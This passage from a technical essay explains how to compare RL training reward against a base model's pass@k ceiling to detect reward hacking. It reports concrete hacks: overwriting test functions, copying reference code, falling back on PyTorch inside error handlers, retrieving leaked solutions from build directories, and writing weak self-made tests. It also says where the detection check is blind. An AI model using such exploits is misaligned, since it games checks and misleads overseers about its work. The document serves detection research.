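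The correction for guessing has to come before pass@k is calculated. Computing pass@16 first gives 0.997, and correcting that figure for a 25% chance of guessing correctly lowers it only to 0.996, because the correction accounts for one guess and the estimate already includes 16.

At large k, the correction magnifies sampling noise. Suppose a model only guesses on a four-option question, so p is exactly 0.25 and the corrected pass@256 should be 0. With 1,024 samples, the standard error of the measured p is about 1.4 percentage points. If the measurement is one standard error too high, p_r comes out at 0.018 and the corrected pass@256 at 0.99. If the measurement is too low, p_r is negative, and the natural choice is to set it to 0. Across many such questions, the corrected ceiling would average about 0.4. Getting a one-standard-error overestimate to add only 0.05 would take about 8 million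 samples per question.

Setting negative values to 0 causes an upward bias, which a team can avoid when it only needs the average for a set of prompts. The ratio C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate of (1 − p)^k, which equals (1 − p_r)^k (1 − p_g)^k. If the guess rate is known, then

1 − [C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] / (1 − p_g)^k

is an unbiased estimate of the corrected pass@k. Single estimates can be far below 0, and the team has to average them as they are. The table gives the resulting standard error for 1,000 prompts on which the model only guesses, with 1,024 samples each and k = 256.

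| Equally likely answers | Guessing floor | Standard error of corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 0.8 points |
| 201 | 0.72 | 1.9 points |
| 101 | 0.92 | 3.0 points |
| 21 | 1.00 | 15 points |
| 4 | 1.00 | unusable |

The correction therefore works for questions with a hundred or more possible answers. It fails for multiple-choice questions, where guessing does the most damage.

The correction also assumes that the guess rate is right for each prompt. If a model always repeats the same guess, its p is 1 on the questions where the guess is correct and 0 on the others. With four options, the correction would count about a quarter of the questions as fully solved. If a model prefers a particular wrong option, the correction can make the ceiling too low. For example, if the model reasons correctly 10% of the time and guesses right in only 10% of the remaining attempts, p is 0.19.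 This is below the assumed guess rate of 0.25, so the correction gives a ceiling of 0 for a question that the model can solve.

The direct answers that Yue and colleagues collected for their filter could provide a measured guess rate, but a model may guess differently after a failed chain of thought than when it answers immediately.

### Reading the reasoning by hand

The most direct way to find lucky guesses is to read the accepted outputs, as Yue and colleagues did for rarely solved problems. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one correct chain of thought, with exact 95% binomial intervals for the base model.

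| Problems | Base model | 95% interval | RLVR-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 80% to 100% | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6 | 36% to 100% | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 47% to 100% | 7 of 8 |

The GSM8K result is good evidence that few of the rarely solved problems in that sample were solved by pure luck. The other two samples are too small to rule out that half of their rarely solved problems were. The AIME problems had also passed the filter for guessable answers, so their result provides little evidence about the 12 problems that the filter removed.

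A problem counts in this check if at least one accepted sample is sound, even if the others were guesses. The check therefore shows whether the model can solve a problem, but not how often it does. If only one of 20 accepted samples is sound, pass@k at moderate k is still much too high.

The outcome also depends on how strict the reader is. Yue and colleagues present a base-model solution to an AIME problem about the residents of a town as an example of correct reasoning. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 when the sum is 2,024, then writes 805 where it should have 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. A lenient reader would accept the solution because the method is sound, but a strict one would reject it.

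When estimating a ceiling, a reviewer can limit manual checks to the accepted samples from prompts with few successes, where a single guess matters most. If 150 such prompts average four accepted samples each, the reviewer has 600 outputs to read.

### Having a model judge the reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) automated this check in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the standard estimator but counts a sample in c only if its answer and chain of thought are both correct.

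Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO on five mathematics benchmarks, with k up to 1,024. They had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each chain of thought three times, with instructions to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts. They reported results under three rules, which accept a chain if at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts are positive.

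With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k rose, and sometimes passed it. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k. Its lead was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model finds sound solutions within a few samples, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

Some of the base model's rejected solutions are plainly wrong. In one, the model assumes that a rhombus is a square, misplaces its center, and still gets the correct answer of 480. In another, it sets up a tetrahedron calculation with the wrong formula, never carries it out, and gives the correct answer of 104.

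The judge is the weak point of the study. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand and report that at least one of the three rules was right in every case. But this is guaranteed whenever the three verdicts differ, because the most lenient rule then accepts the chain and the strictest rejects it. They also calculate that false acceptances under the strictest rule fall exponentially with the number of verdicts. This calculation requires the errors to be independent, but a model that misses a mistake once is likely to miss it again. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that even nine different frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes.

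The judge's errors can move the ceiling either way. The instruction to look for missing steps may lead the judge to reject short but valid solutions, which lowers the ceiling. Accepting invalid chains raises it, and this effect grows with k. If a model guesses an AIME answer once in 1,000 tries and the judge accepts a tenth of those guesses, the accepted guesses alone give a CoT-Pass@1024 of 0.10, compared with 0.64 without a judge.

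The study also tested only one pair of models, and each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the result may not hold for other models or problems. Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning on most of the rarely solved problems they checked, but they used a smaller model and a filtered set of problems, and they had people read the reasoning.

A ceiling that counts only soundly reasoned answers can't be compared directly with an ordinary training reward, which checks only the final answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model's answers to most of the easier training questions were nearly always correct after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers came with flawed reasoning. The reward in such a run could exceed a CoT-Pass@K ceiling without the model exploiting the grader. To make the two comparable, the judge that checks reasoning for the ceiling would also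 have to grade the training rollouts.

### Memorized answers

The model that gave the answer 104 without a calculation may have memorized it. Wen and colleagues saw the largest gap between the two models on AIME 2025. That exam came out after the base model's training data ended, so neither model could have memorized its answers in pre-training.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested whether Qwen2.5 models had memorized benchmark questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest word for word for more than half of the questions, but for almost none in a newer benchmark. The researchers then wrote a program that generates long arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen. Training on these problems brought steady gains with correct rewards, but not with random or incorrect ones.

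Memorized answers raise pass@k, but a team that uses the ceiling only to detect reward hacking does not have to remove them. An RLVR run can make a memorized answer more likely without exploiting the verifier, so a ceiling that excluded these answers would cause false alarms. Memorization matters more if the team wants to know whether the model has learned to solve new problems. In that case, the team can change the numbers in each problem, recompute the answers, and compare pass@k on the two versions.

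### Verifier false positives

Verifier false positives accumulate with k, as lucky guesses do. If a base model exploits the verifier in a fraction e of its samples, at the same rate on every prompt, then exploits alone make a fraction 1 − (1 − e)^k of the prompts count as solved.

In one coding setup, a model could pass by redefining the function that ran its tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B did or attempted this in 0.09% of its samples. At that rate, the exploit would appear at least once for 21% of prompts at k = 256 and 60% at k = 1,024. These are upper limits, because some attempts fail and exploits may cluster on a few prompts. After 200 steps of GRPO, about 79% of the model's attempts at test problems passed only because of the exploit. A ceiling measured before training with the same grader would already have included much of that reward.

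Training affects exploits and guesses differently. Wen and colleagues prove that an idealized form of GRPO favors sound reasoning as long as it leads to an accepted answer more often than flawed reasoning does. This condition holds for most lucky guesses, but not for an exploit that works every time, because the verifier accepts the exploit at least as often as sound reasoning.

How often a verifier accepts wrong answers depends on its type. According to *Checking the Checkers*, rule-based answer checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They reject 7% to 14% of correct answers, but at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct. Language model judges tend to accept too many answers, and one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. If those errors were independent across samples, a prompt that the model could never solve would have a measured pass@16 of 0.999.

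### Leaky and hardened test suites

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how false positives in ordinary unit tests affect training. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The experiment used 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per task.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps in two ways, with five random seeds each. One group of runs was rewarded for passing the original, leaky tests and the other for passing the additional tests, with everything else the same. Zhang then scored both groups with the additional tests on 292 other problems.

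The runs with the leaky tests earned 8.37 points more training reward but scored 0.20 points lower on the other problems (90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 lower). The extra reward therefore came with almost no difference in ability.

Most of the wrong programs were of kinds the model already wrote before training. Zhang drew 16 samples per task from the untrained model, and 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. This share hardly changed during training, going from 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of the run to 15.2% in the last. Zhang also looked at 11 of the most persistent leaks. For nine of them, the characteristic error was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models'. If a team measured the ceiling with the original tests, these programs would raise both the ceiling and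 the reward, so the team could not detect them by comparing the two.

The check before training also predicted well where false positives would occur. On tasks where it found a leak, 45.9% of rewarded programs in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. But 16 samples miss rare errors, and the training rollouts revealed leaks in 74 tasks that the check had rated clean. A ceiling at k = 256 is sensitive to these rare errors, so the team should apply the stricter tests to every sample it draws for the ceiling.

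Stricter tests can also give wrong results. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and confirmed that only 48% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. For two other small models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%.

### Errors that work on many prompts

Zhang's false positives did not grow during training, while the test-overwriting exploit became dominant. *Wrong the Same Way*, from November 2026, suggests that this is because each of Zhang's leaks accepts particular wrong programs on a particular task, whereas overwriting the tests works on every task.

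The paper tests this idea with a tiny transformer that learns 64 single-digit multiplications. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. The number of these errors stayed fixed while the number of prompts sharing the same wrong answer varied. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs. With GRPO, which learns from sampled answers, it rose by 66 percentage points.

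This happens because all prompts share the model's parameters. A wrong answer becomes more likely on every prompt when the grader accepts it on one, and less likely when the grader rejects it on another. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model.

They also compared two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors. Fixing the error that all prompts shared gave a final accuracy 8 points higher than fixing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. The experiment used a very small model and errors that the researchers planted, and they present the link to Zhang's results as a hypothesis. Still, the result is a good reason to begin with any exploit in the base-model samples that would work on many prompts, even if it is rare.

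### Which grader to use

The ceiling should count only samples that pass both the training verifier and a stricter check. Using the stricter check alone could include samples that the training verifier rejects. This is a real possibility with MBPP, where the original and additional test sets share no tests on 313 of 378 tasks.

A team can grade all its samples with the training verifier, then apply a stricter check only to the accepted ones. For code, this can be a larger test suite, run where the model's program cannot alter the tests. For mathematics, a person can read the reasoning on rarely solved prompts, or a model can do so if a person has spot-checked its verdicts.

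The same samples then give two ceilings. The one from the training verifier is too high if that verifier accepts wrong outputs, and the one from both checks is too low if the stricter check rejects correct ones. If the two ceilings differ widely, the team should read the outputs the graders disagree on and fix whichever grader is wrong, preferably before training starts. In Zhang's experiment, about half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks, so much of this work would have involved only a few tasks.

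## Comparing training reward with the ceiling

The comparison is between the mean training reward on a group of prompts and an upper confidence bound on the base model's coverage of that group. Grouping matters because reward on the hardest prompts can rise far above the base model's ceiling while the average over all prompts barely changes. An invented training run illustrates the steps.

### Before training starts

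The run makes 32 passes through 1,000 training prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt in each pass. Each prompt therefore gets 256 rollouts, which is a natural lower limit for k, so the team sets k to 256. It fixes k, the sampling settings, the graders and the rule for raising an alarm before seeing the reward, because someone who picks k afterwards can get almost any verdict.

The team then draws 1,024 samples per prompt from the base model and counts those that pass both the training verifier and a stricter check. If the training verifier accepted only exploits for a prompt, that prompt counts as unsolved. Using the training verifier alone would group it with the solvable prompts, where hacking is hardest to notice.

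The team uses these counts to sort the prompts into four groups. The bounds need fresh samples, so the team draws 1,024 more for each prompt in the two hardest groups, which adds 30% to the compute used for the measurement. The two easiest groups don't need new samples because their ceiling is close to 1.

| Successes in the first 1,024 samples | Prompts | Estimated pass@256 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
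| None | 100 | 0 | 0.0075 |
| 1 to 10 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 11 to 102 | 300 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 103 or more | 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

None of the 102,400 new samples for the hardest group succeeds, so its mean pass@256 is at most 0.75% according to the group limit. For the next group of 200 prompts and for the whole set, each bound is the corresponding estimate plus 1.64 worst-case standard errors.

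Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, and the team makes four group comparisons. Using 98.75% confidence for each keeps the chance that any bound is too low to at most 5%. This raises the bound for the hardest group from 0.75% to 1.1%, which makes no practical difference here.

### The comparison during training

Halfway through the run, the model finds an exploit that works on some of the hardest prompts. The example holds the reward on all other prompts constant to isolate the exploit's effect.

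| Group, by base-model successes | Upper bound | Mean reward, pass 16 | Mean reward, pass 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0075 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 to 102 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 103 or more | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| All prompts | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The whole-set reward rises by 3 points and stays far below the estimated ceiling of 0.85. But on the hardest group, the reward is 40 times the bound. Even if the exploit worked every time on all 100 prompts, the whole-set mean would reach only 0.64.

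Training reward is noisy, especially for a small group. If each step uses 128 prompts, only about 13 of them come from the hardest group. Suppose the model always hacks 30 of that group's 100 prompts and never hacks the rest. The group's reward in a single step then has a standard error of about 12 points, because it depends on which prompts are drawn. A full pass includes every prompt once, so this source of noise disappears. The group's 800 rollouts from that pass give a standard error of at most 1.6 points, which makes a full pass a sensible unit for the comparison.

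Checking repeatedly requires no extra sampling, since the run already logs its rewards, but it makes false alarms more likely. If the true reward on the hardest group were exactly at its bound of 0.75%, a pass would contain six accepted rollouts on average. Eleven or more would occur about 4% of the time, so 11 is a reasonable alarm threshold for one check. But over 32 passes, the same threshold would give at least one false alarm 75% of the time. A threshold of 15 keeps that chance below 5%, and only raises the reward needed to trigger the alarm from 1.4% to 1.9%.

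The logged reward may need to be converted before it is compared with the ceiling. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train one model for several kinds of computer tasks and give most of the sampling budget to tasks that the model has solved but does not yet solve reliably. They warn that the training reward may not rise under this scheme even when the model improves. A team with unequal sampling should average the rewards within each prompt and then across prompts, including any groups that the training algorithm discards because every rollout failed. On most of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues also cut the reward by 20% when a rollout exceeds its budget. A team using such a rule would have to compare the ceiling with the share of accepted rollouts instead of the raw reward.

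### Why hacking shows on hard prompts

The ceiling is lowest on prompts that the model never solves. An exploit is the only output that earns any reward on these prompts, so the training algorithm reinforces it alone. If the model solves a prompt half the time, an exploit has to compete with correct solutions that earn the same reward.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) describes a likely case. The researchers trained models to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. Each task supplies working code in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and asks for a faster replacement. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch code or inherited from it. Sometimes it wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. The outputs were correct because the original code still computed them.

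Baronio and colleagues think the hacked kernels were probably the only ones earning any reward, since the model could not write correct ones, and that comparing rollouts within each group then reinforced the hacks disproportionately. They infer this and give no success rates for the small model. If they are right, the model's ceiling without hacks was close to zero, and the reward would have exceeded it almost immediately. But a ceiling measured with the original grader could have been much higher, because a base model can easily find the exploit of copying the reference code.

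They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model, and gave no reward to outputs with PyTorch operators or error handlers. The stronger model had also hacked tasks that combine several operations, by rewriting the simple ones and leaving the compute-intensive one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. A more capable base model therefore reduces the pressure to hack but doesn't remove it.

In these runs, a correct kernel earns 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch, so the raw reward isn't binary and can exceed 1. Instead of the raw reward, a team could compare the share of kernels that are correct, or that exceed a chosen speed, with the base model's coverage by the same criterion.

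Zhang and colleagues measured how often hacking occurred. Their CodeWorld tasks ask a model to add a feature to an existing software project, and the verifier rewards the result only if all the required tests pass. In one early run, the model found copies of the target code in places such as build directories, package archives and caches. It did this in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and 42.84% of the rewarded ones.

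Together, these figures imply that at most 29% of the rollouts earned a reward, and that leaked solutions added at most 12 percentage points to the share of accepted rollouts. Comparing the overall reward with any ceiling above 29% would therefore not have revealed the leaks. Comparing them by difficulty might have, since 82.66% of the tasks in a later comparison had no success in eight screening attempts. Zhang and colleagues do not break the leaks down by difficulty, so it is uncertain how many occurred on tasks the model could not otherwise solve.

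The screening results could not serve as a ceiling. Zhang and colleagues screened the tasks with a different, faster model, and eight failures on a task are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. Within 25 training steps, the model solved 33 of the 2,559 unsolved tasks under one sampling method and 15 under the other. With so few screening attempts, those successes do not show that the model had exceeded its original abilities.

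### How honest training can cross the ceiling

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The model succeeds about once in a million samples, so its pass@256 is about 0.0002. No practical number of samples would distinguish this problem from an impossible one, and training on it alone would almost never produce a reward.

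But the training set may also contain five-step problems that use the same skills. The model solves these in about 3% of attempts, so a group of eight rollouts includes at least one success 22% of the time. Training on them can make each step more reliable. At 90% reliability per step, the model solves the 20-step problem 12% of the time, and at 98% it solves it 67% of the time. The reward then far exceeds the ceiling, even though the model has not used an exploit or learned any new steps.

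The argument shows that honest crossings are possible, but not how common they are. The exact-schedule gain in the Activity Scheduling task is one example of a large increase in what a model can solve. Three other studies measured coverage before and after training, but their results depend heavily on how many samples and problems they used.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. They used 100 test questions in each of three categories and drew 64 samples per question. One category, bridge questions, requires two searches, with the second depending on what the first finds. Coverage on these questions rose from 77% to 81%. The trained model solved five of them that the base model had failed, but no longer solved one other.

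Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the model could do, but too few questions changed to establish this. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. A checkpoint from slightly earlier in the same run covered 78%, only one point more than the base model. Their finding that reinforcement learning covered more bridge questions than imitation of expert solutions is better supported. Nine questions were solved only after reinforcement learning, and one only after imitation.

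Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report larger gains on mathematics. They trained five models in three rounds. At the start of each round, they drew 256 answers per training problem to find the problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model and trained it with GRPO on a range of suitably difficult problems. Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with plain RLVR.

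If each problem is counted once per model, the base models failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The totals also imply that the trained models failed 38 problems that their base models had solved. Sampling noise alone would produce roughly as many losses as gains, so it cannot explain the result. The counts contain an error for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the paper lists 86 unsolved problems but the reported pass@256 scores imply 53. Leaving that model out gives 173 gains and 33 losses.

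The base models may also have been better than their measured scores. Three of the five scored 0% at pass@1 on AIME 2024, including a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the outputs of a strong reasoning model. That Qwen3-8B version scored only 15.2% on MATH500, which would be surprising unless many outputs were cut off or unreadable. Cai and colleagues do not state an output limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from shorter or better-formatted answers.

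The teacher's solutions also bring in information that the base model did not have, and each round measures the ceiling before the model is fine-tuned on them. A team using this method should measure the ceiling again after the fine-tuning and before the reinforcement learning. Otherwise it could mistake the teacher's effect for reward hacking or for something learned from the reward.

Baronio and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without a teacher also increased coverage. With 128 independent attempts at each of 100 unseen kernel tasks, QwQ-32B solved 54%, while a version trained on single attempts solved 73%. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise. Some of it could still come from formatting, because the evaluation accepts only kernels written in a particular style of CUDA.

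The table compares these results. Its last column gives the highest success rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with failing every attempt at a problem.

| Study and training | k | Problems | Base coverage | Trained coverage | Highest p after k failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, bridge questions | 64 | 100 | 77% | 81% | 4.6% |
| Baronio and colleagues, single attempts | 128 | 100 | 54% | 73% | 2.3% |
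| Cai and colleagues, curriculum, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 | 256 | 500 | 73.6% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| Cai and colleagues, plain RLVR, Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500 | 256 | 500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Cai and colleagues, plain RLVR, Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 | 256 | 30 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 1.2% |

The last two rows show that the same training method can either widen or narrow coverage. The loss of 18 points on 500 problems is far too large to be sampling noise. It fits the overtaking that Yue and colleagues reported, though Yang's retest found limited statistical support for that result. The gain on AIME 2025 is about seven problems and could come from repaired formatting.

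*MATH-Beyond* (2025) tests expansion more directly. It collects mathematics problems that a set of open models with up to 8 billion parameters failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Solving them after training should therefore require more than making existing solutions more frequent. Two models trained extensively with reinforcement learning did poorly on the benchmark at k = 1,024, which suggests that large expansions are uncommon with standard methods.

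A base model that fails a problem 1,024 times could still have a 0.29% success rate, which would give it a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in another 1,024 attempts. Because these problems were selected for the base model's failures, a few successes after training are little evidence that training helped unless the base model also gets a new set of attempts.

These gains in coverage don't imply that training reward would cross a whole-set ceiling. The model trained by Zhai and colleagues answered 33.5% of bridge questions at pass@1, slightly less than the base model's 36.3% and far below its coverage of 77%. In their main evaluation, Baronio and colleagues counted up to eight rounds of revision as one attempt. Their best trained model succeeded in 46% of attempts, less than the 56% of tasks that the base model solved at least once in 16 attempts. In the experiments by Cai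 and colleagues, no trained model's pass@1 exceeded its base model's pass@256 on any benchmark.

Training reward could more plausibly exceed the bound without hacking in the hardest group, where the bound is below 1%. A model that learned to reliably solve just two of that group's 100 prompts would exceed it. Exceeding the bound there is strong evidence that something has changed since the base model, but it does not show that hacking is the cause.

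### Hacking that stays below the ceiling

The comparison has almost no power to detect exploitation of the verifier on prompts that the base model already solves. In the worked example, 700 prompts have a bound of 1.00 and a mean reward of 0.70. If the model learned to exploit the verifier on all of them, the reward for the whole set would rise from 0.57 to 0.78, still below the ceiling. No group except the hardest would exceed its bound.

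Hacking can also replace correct solutions without changing the reward. Deng and colleagues studied coding runs in which a model could earn the full reward by writing its own weak test function. They counted an output as a hack if it contained such a function, even when its solution also passed the real tests. The model earns the same reward for that output as for an honest one, so comparing the reward with a ceiling can't distinguish the two.

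The team can cover this gap by applying the stricter check to a random sample of accepted rollouts from every group after each pass. If 300 sampled rollouts from a group all pass the check, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that group's accepted rollouts are hacks the check can detect. This audit is most useful for the easy groups, which produce most of the reward and for which the ceiling provides no protection.

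### Why the ceiling does not predict hacking

Whether a run starts to hack depends on much more than the base model, prompts and sampling settings that determine the ceiling. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs on programming problems with two small Qwen3 models and graders that the models could exploit. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point.

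With the same starting model, the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate all affected when hacking began. More rollouts per prompt could make it start earlier, probably because a larger group is more likely to include a rare hack. Moving from easy prompts to hard ones also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct solutions become rarer once training reaches the hard prompts, and so compete less with hacks. This fits Baronio and colleagues' explanation for their kernels, but neither study tested it directly.

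Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four prompt orderings that should delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones. Hacking can therefore begin at very different times in two runs that start from the same model and have the same ceiling.

Runs of the same recipe also differ. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five others with identical settings, the typical error was 23.5%, compared with 11.3% for the simulator. A clean result in one run therefore gives limited reassurance about the next, so a team should repeat the comparison in every run, even if it reuses the ceiling.

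### What to examine after a crossing

In the last pass of the worked example, the verifier accepted 240 of the 800 rollouts from the hardest group. The easiest check is whether the training and measurement settings match. The next is to compare the reward with the format-only ceiling, if the team has measured one.

The next step is to check how the 240 accepted rollouts are distributed across prompts and to read some from as many prompts as possible. Success on every attempt at 30 prompts suggests something specific to those prompts, such as leaked answers, while occasional success on nearly all 100 suggests a general exploit or improvement. Reading is essential because some hacks pass any test. The code the CodeWorld model recovered was a copy of the correct implementation, so a larger test suite would have accepted it too.

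The team can then apply the stricter grader to all 240. If 200 fail and 40 pass, the reward from outputs that pass both checks is 5%, still more than six times the bound. The model has been hacking the reward, but it may also have learned to solve some of the prompts, or the estimate of the base model's ceiling may have been too low. Drawing more base-model samples on the prompts behind those 40 rollouts, including some at a lower temperature, can help distinguish these last two explanations.

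When a suspected hack relies on something in the environment, a direct test is to remove what it relies on and sample the trained model again. Zhang and colleagues removed build files, duplicate source code, and the Git history that exposed fixes, and they protected the test files from changes. If the success rate on the 100 prompts then falls from 30% to nearly zero, the model had depended on the leak, but if the rate hardly changes, that leak was not the cause of the model's success.

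Held-out prompts help distinguish general learning from memorization. The team needs a second set of similar prompts that the base model also failed, and should use fresh samples to bound its pass@k on them. If the trained model solves these prompts under the stricter grader, that suggests it has learned something general. Success only on the training prompts points to memorized answers or leaks specific to those prompts. The training verifier alone is not enough, since an exploit that works on many prompts will also raise the held-out reward.

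If the cause is hacking, the team can return to a checkpoint from before the reward crossed the ceiling and resume training with a repaired grader. One repair may not be enough. On office tasks graded partly by a language model, Zhang and colleagues found a rollout that received full reward even though the system had rejected 90 of its tool calls. They went back to an earlier checkpoint three times, tightening the rules each time, before training stayed stable.

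Each repair also makes the old ceiling outdated. If only the grader changed, regrading the stored base-model samples is enough. If the repair changed the files or tools available to the model, the team has to draw new samples, because the base model might also have used those files or tools.
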